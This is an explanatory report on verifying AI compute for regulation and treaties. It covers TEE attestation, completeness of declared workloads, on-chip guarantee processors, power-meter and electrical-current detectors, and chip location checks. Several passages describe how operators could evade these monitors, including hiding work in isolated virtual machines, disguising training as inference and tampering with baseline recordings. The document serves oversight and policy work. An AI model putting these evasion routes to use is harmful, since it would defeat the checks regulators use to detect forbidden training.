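Unmitigated Risk supports confidential computing but considers its weaknesses structural. The industry used technology designed for one threat model to address another because it was already available. Customers then depended on it, which made it harder to replace even after researchers documented the gaps. Using cloud TEEs to enforce a treaty could repeat this pattern. Gloria Z also accepts that companies gain little from defending their products against the most extreme adversaries.

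AMD's firmware fix is encouraging, but adding freshness protection to server memory would probably require new hardware. The need to trust the chip maker's keys is harder to address, and Gloria Z lists it among the problems with no settled design.

Current TEEs, seals and surprise inspections may be enough for a national regulator. A company that tampered with its servers would risk prosecution, and one of its technicians might report it. These deterrents are much weaker against a government that has ordered the tampering itself, so a treaty between rivals would need stronger hardware.

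Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that this total is about as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for such rules to be practical.

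## Verifying a whole data centre

Even a TEE that resisted every attack would attest to only one virtual machine. A regulator wants to know whether anything forbidden is running in the data centre. To find out, an inspector has to account for all the computation in the building, including any the operator has left out of its records.

### Three tests of a declared workload

Proposals for inspecting AI companies often start with a declaration, as nuclear inspections do. Gloria Z describes a company that declares that its 10,000 GPUs only run inference for a particular set of models. For each piece of work, it logs the time, the server, the model, and hashes of the input and output. An inspector then has to test the log in three ways:

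| Test | What the inspector has to establish | What a TEE contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The declared work ran as described, on the declared model | Reviewed software writes the log, and the hardware signs that software's measurement |
| Compliance with policy | The work followed the rules, such as using an approved model with a safety filter | A reviewer can read the code and match it to the measurement |
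| Completeness | Nothing else ran, on these chips or on any others | Very little |

The licensed server A from the earlier example, which has the measurement 639, could pass the tests for accuracy and compliance if its report is genuine.

Completeness is much harder to verify, because a TEE isolates virtual machines from each other as well as from the host. Suppose a server has eight GPUs, each assigned to a separate confidential virtual machine. Seven of the machines could return the measurement 639 while the eighth trained a forbidden model. All seven reports would be true, and none of those seven machines could inspect the eighth.

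The inspector could demand a report from every GPU in the building. Gloria Z thinks this might establish completeness within one site, but the inspector would need a full list of the GPUs. Each report also describes the GPU's state at only one moment, so the operator could assign a GPU to a different virtual machine between checks.

### What 1% of the chips can do

A small gap in the accounts can hide a large training run. Suppose each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator hides 1% of the total:

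10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z takes the figure of 10²⁴ operations from the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The hidden GPUs would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Training rarely uses a chip's full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured 550 trillion operations a second for each GPU in their training test. At that rate, the same 100 GPUs would need about 210 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. An inspector enforcing that threshold over a year would still have to account for more than 99% of the site's computation.

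### Proposals that change the chip

In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that signed firmware on each AI chip occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would collect the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each one. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of hidden training.

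This approach doesn't require inspectors to examine every chip, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. If 1% of the chips had recorded a forbidden run, the chance of missing it in a random sample of 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The scheme needs firmware that the operator can't bypass and a reliable way to prove that a training record is genuine. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

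Also in 2023, the start-up Mithril Security and the non-profit Future of Life Institute explored using enclaves to let a model's owner control how a customer uses the model. The enclave runs the model, and the owner checks the enclave's attestation. This protects the owner, but it doesn't limit what the customer does with other software on the same hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the sealed "guarantee processor" described earlier to each AI chip or small group of chips. The processor would cover everything the chip did, whichever virtual machine was using it. This would close the gap left by an ordinary TEE for chips that had the device.

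The guarantee processors could also combine their records. An inspector might learn that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

The processor could report what the chip had done, or it could block work that broke a set of rules. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could have the power to change those rules. Devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would let the parties fix flaws and change the rules without replacing hardware.

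Nobody has yet built this system for AI chips. It needs an enclosure that can resist tampering by a government, a processor design that rival states would trust, and methods for turning records from thousands of chips into a reliable claim about a training run. Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the verification methods to take several years to develop. An early version could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on seals and cameras for physical protection.

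Even with a finished device, inspectors would have to monitor factories and register powerful chips, because a state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by making them without the device. The device also couldn't show what a user intends to do with a result, because a search for security flaws may look the same whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing could be abused. They suggest either requiring several major states to approve any rule or using the devices only for reporting. Reporting alone would give governments no new way to block a computation, but violations would have to be dealt with by other means.

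### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long. Facilities also meter their electricity, which can reveal a large cluster. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counters and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

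The chip appears to have enough space for the security hardware. The alternative design mentioned earlier, which spreads small security blocks across the chip, could use 10,000 blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together, the blocks would have fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But the design has no working prototype.

Ansari's later taxonomy covers inference and is more encouraging. For 15 of the 20 mechanisms, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. However, Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

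Complete verification needs to cover inference as well as training, because a company can make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers. Ansari suggests that if a model can try a problem many times, it might need only 10²⁴ training operations to gain an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶. An inspector who looked only for large training runs could miss such a system.

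### Rerunning work and timing the answers

Some checks don't rely on the chip's own report. An inspector can pick log entries at random and rerun the work to see whether the output matches. In one protocol Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the inspector selects packets from that traffic. The operator must then show that each selected packet belongs to a logged workload and reproduce the result. The rerun can be done in a confidential virtual machine so that the inspector doesn't see the prompt or the weights.

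Checking a random sample of log entries is a strong test of the log's accuracy. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It is a weaker test of completeness, since the inspector can't select work that never entered the log. But it prevents the operator from inflating the declared work to make the hardware look fully occupied.

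Memory challenges test whether a GPU holds the data its operator declared. The inspector asks for a calculation on randomly chosen parts of the declared weights and allows very little time. A GPU with the weights in its own memory can answer quickly, but one holding another model instead has to fetch them first. Copying 100 gigabytes to a GPU takes about two seconds at normal speed, while the GPU can read that much from its own memory in a small fraction of the time.

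*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory check of this kind along with several timed puzzles. One puzzle uses the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's computation. If another program is already using the part of the GPU that does these multiplications, the answer arrives late. The method needs no trusted firmware or enclave, so it could work even if the operator controlled both the host and the GPU.

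The results are indications rather than proof. Monfared and colleagues don't claim the puzzles can withstand every adversary, and a late answer could have an innocent cause. The puzzles also use electricity and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell, which limits how often an inspector could reasonably send them.

### How much a power meter can rule out

An inspector could also install power meters that the operator can't alter. Every calculation uses energy, so a building's power draw should limit how much computation can be done inside it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is, using measurements from NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

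The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can see. For declared work in one common format, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The inspector has to allow for the higher cost, even if the work actually used less. Hidden work could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is:

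h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the GPU uses apart from its calculations. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The worst case for the inspector is when h is 0.42, where both limits give 1.16. The inspector then can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100% because some number formats run faster than others.

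This is an upper limit, and an operator may not be able to reach it. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. Extra information narrows the limit considerably:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power draw and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
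| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested parts of a real model | 7.1% |
| Also that the GPU was never in its lowest-power idle state | 5.9% |

Rerunning the work helps little unless the inspector knows the original clock speed, because the operator could have run it at a different speed from the rerun. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing the clock speed is ready to deploy. An antenna beside the rack might eventually measure it.

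Even the best figure in the table isn't good enough for the earlier example. If an operator could hide 5.9% of the computation across 10,000 GPUs, it could perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 20 days. This is only illustrative, because the study measured individual GPUs and doesn't offer a formula for a whole data centre. A real facility could be harder to check, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

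### Recognising training from the electrical current

Measuring electrical current may be more useful for identifying what kind of work a GPU is doing. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which leaves a pattern in the current that inference doesn't. GPUs report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore put a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200.

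Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other types of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods, and tested each method on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the methods, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

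The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the hidden 1% in the earlier example consisted of 100 whole GPUs, they would take between 161 and 377 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, instead of 116. The delay would give inspectors more time to find the training by other means.

A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a detector that learned only from recordings of permitted inference and idle time, then flagged anything that looked different. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200.

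The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

These results are impressive, but they come from one GPU running one small model with 168 million parameters. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs. The disguises weren't designed to defeat this detector, and the probe missed some of the current that reaches the GPU by another route. The continuous test included less than half an hour of declared inference, and the GPU was idle for the rest of the permitted time, so the false alarm rate is very uncertain.

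If each GPU raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors might have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many GPUs raising alarms together, which a large training run would probably cause.

The recordings of permitted work are the weakest part of the method. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly ran training while the inspector was making the recordings, the detector could later miss hidden training without any unusual alarms to alert the inspector.

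Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the detector still worked. Even this might miss a fault, because some hidden training looks more like permitted work than ordinary training does. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector that learned from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

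An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The detector also flagged almost all non-AI work, which may break no rule except the requirement to declare it. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The inspector needs physical access to the machines to install and protect the probes.

### Where the chips are

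These checks apply only to chips that the inspector knows about. Smuggled chips in an undeclared building could escape them, which is why location checks have become part of the debate over export controls. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

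One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. An operator can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip has to sign the reply with a key that nobody has copied, or another computer could reply in its place.

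NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool uses communication delays and server data to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presented the requirement as a response to possible smuggling. The tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

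Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered senators' questions about smuggling at a hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for these chips. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. It could be a timed location check, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would also qualify.

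The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, had argued in 2025 against putting kill switches or back doors in chips, because attackers could exploit them. That is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but a chip can report its location without a kill switch.

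Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could implement the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. The company's new requirement for overseas providers is better evidence that some form of location check is practical, but it doesn't show that the check would work against a determined smuggler.

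Opponents also fear that the bill would hurt exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis replied in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. All three companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the law.

Negotiators had included the Chip Security Act in the annual US defence bill by 9 December, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Both houses of Congress still had to vote on the final text.

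Rehman, who supports stronger checks but has no legal training, thinks the March version is too slow and too weak. In particular, it doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice, so a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move evidence before they arrived.
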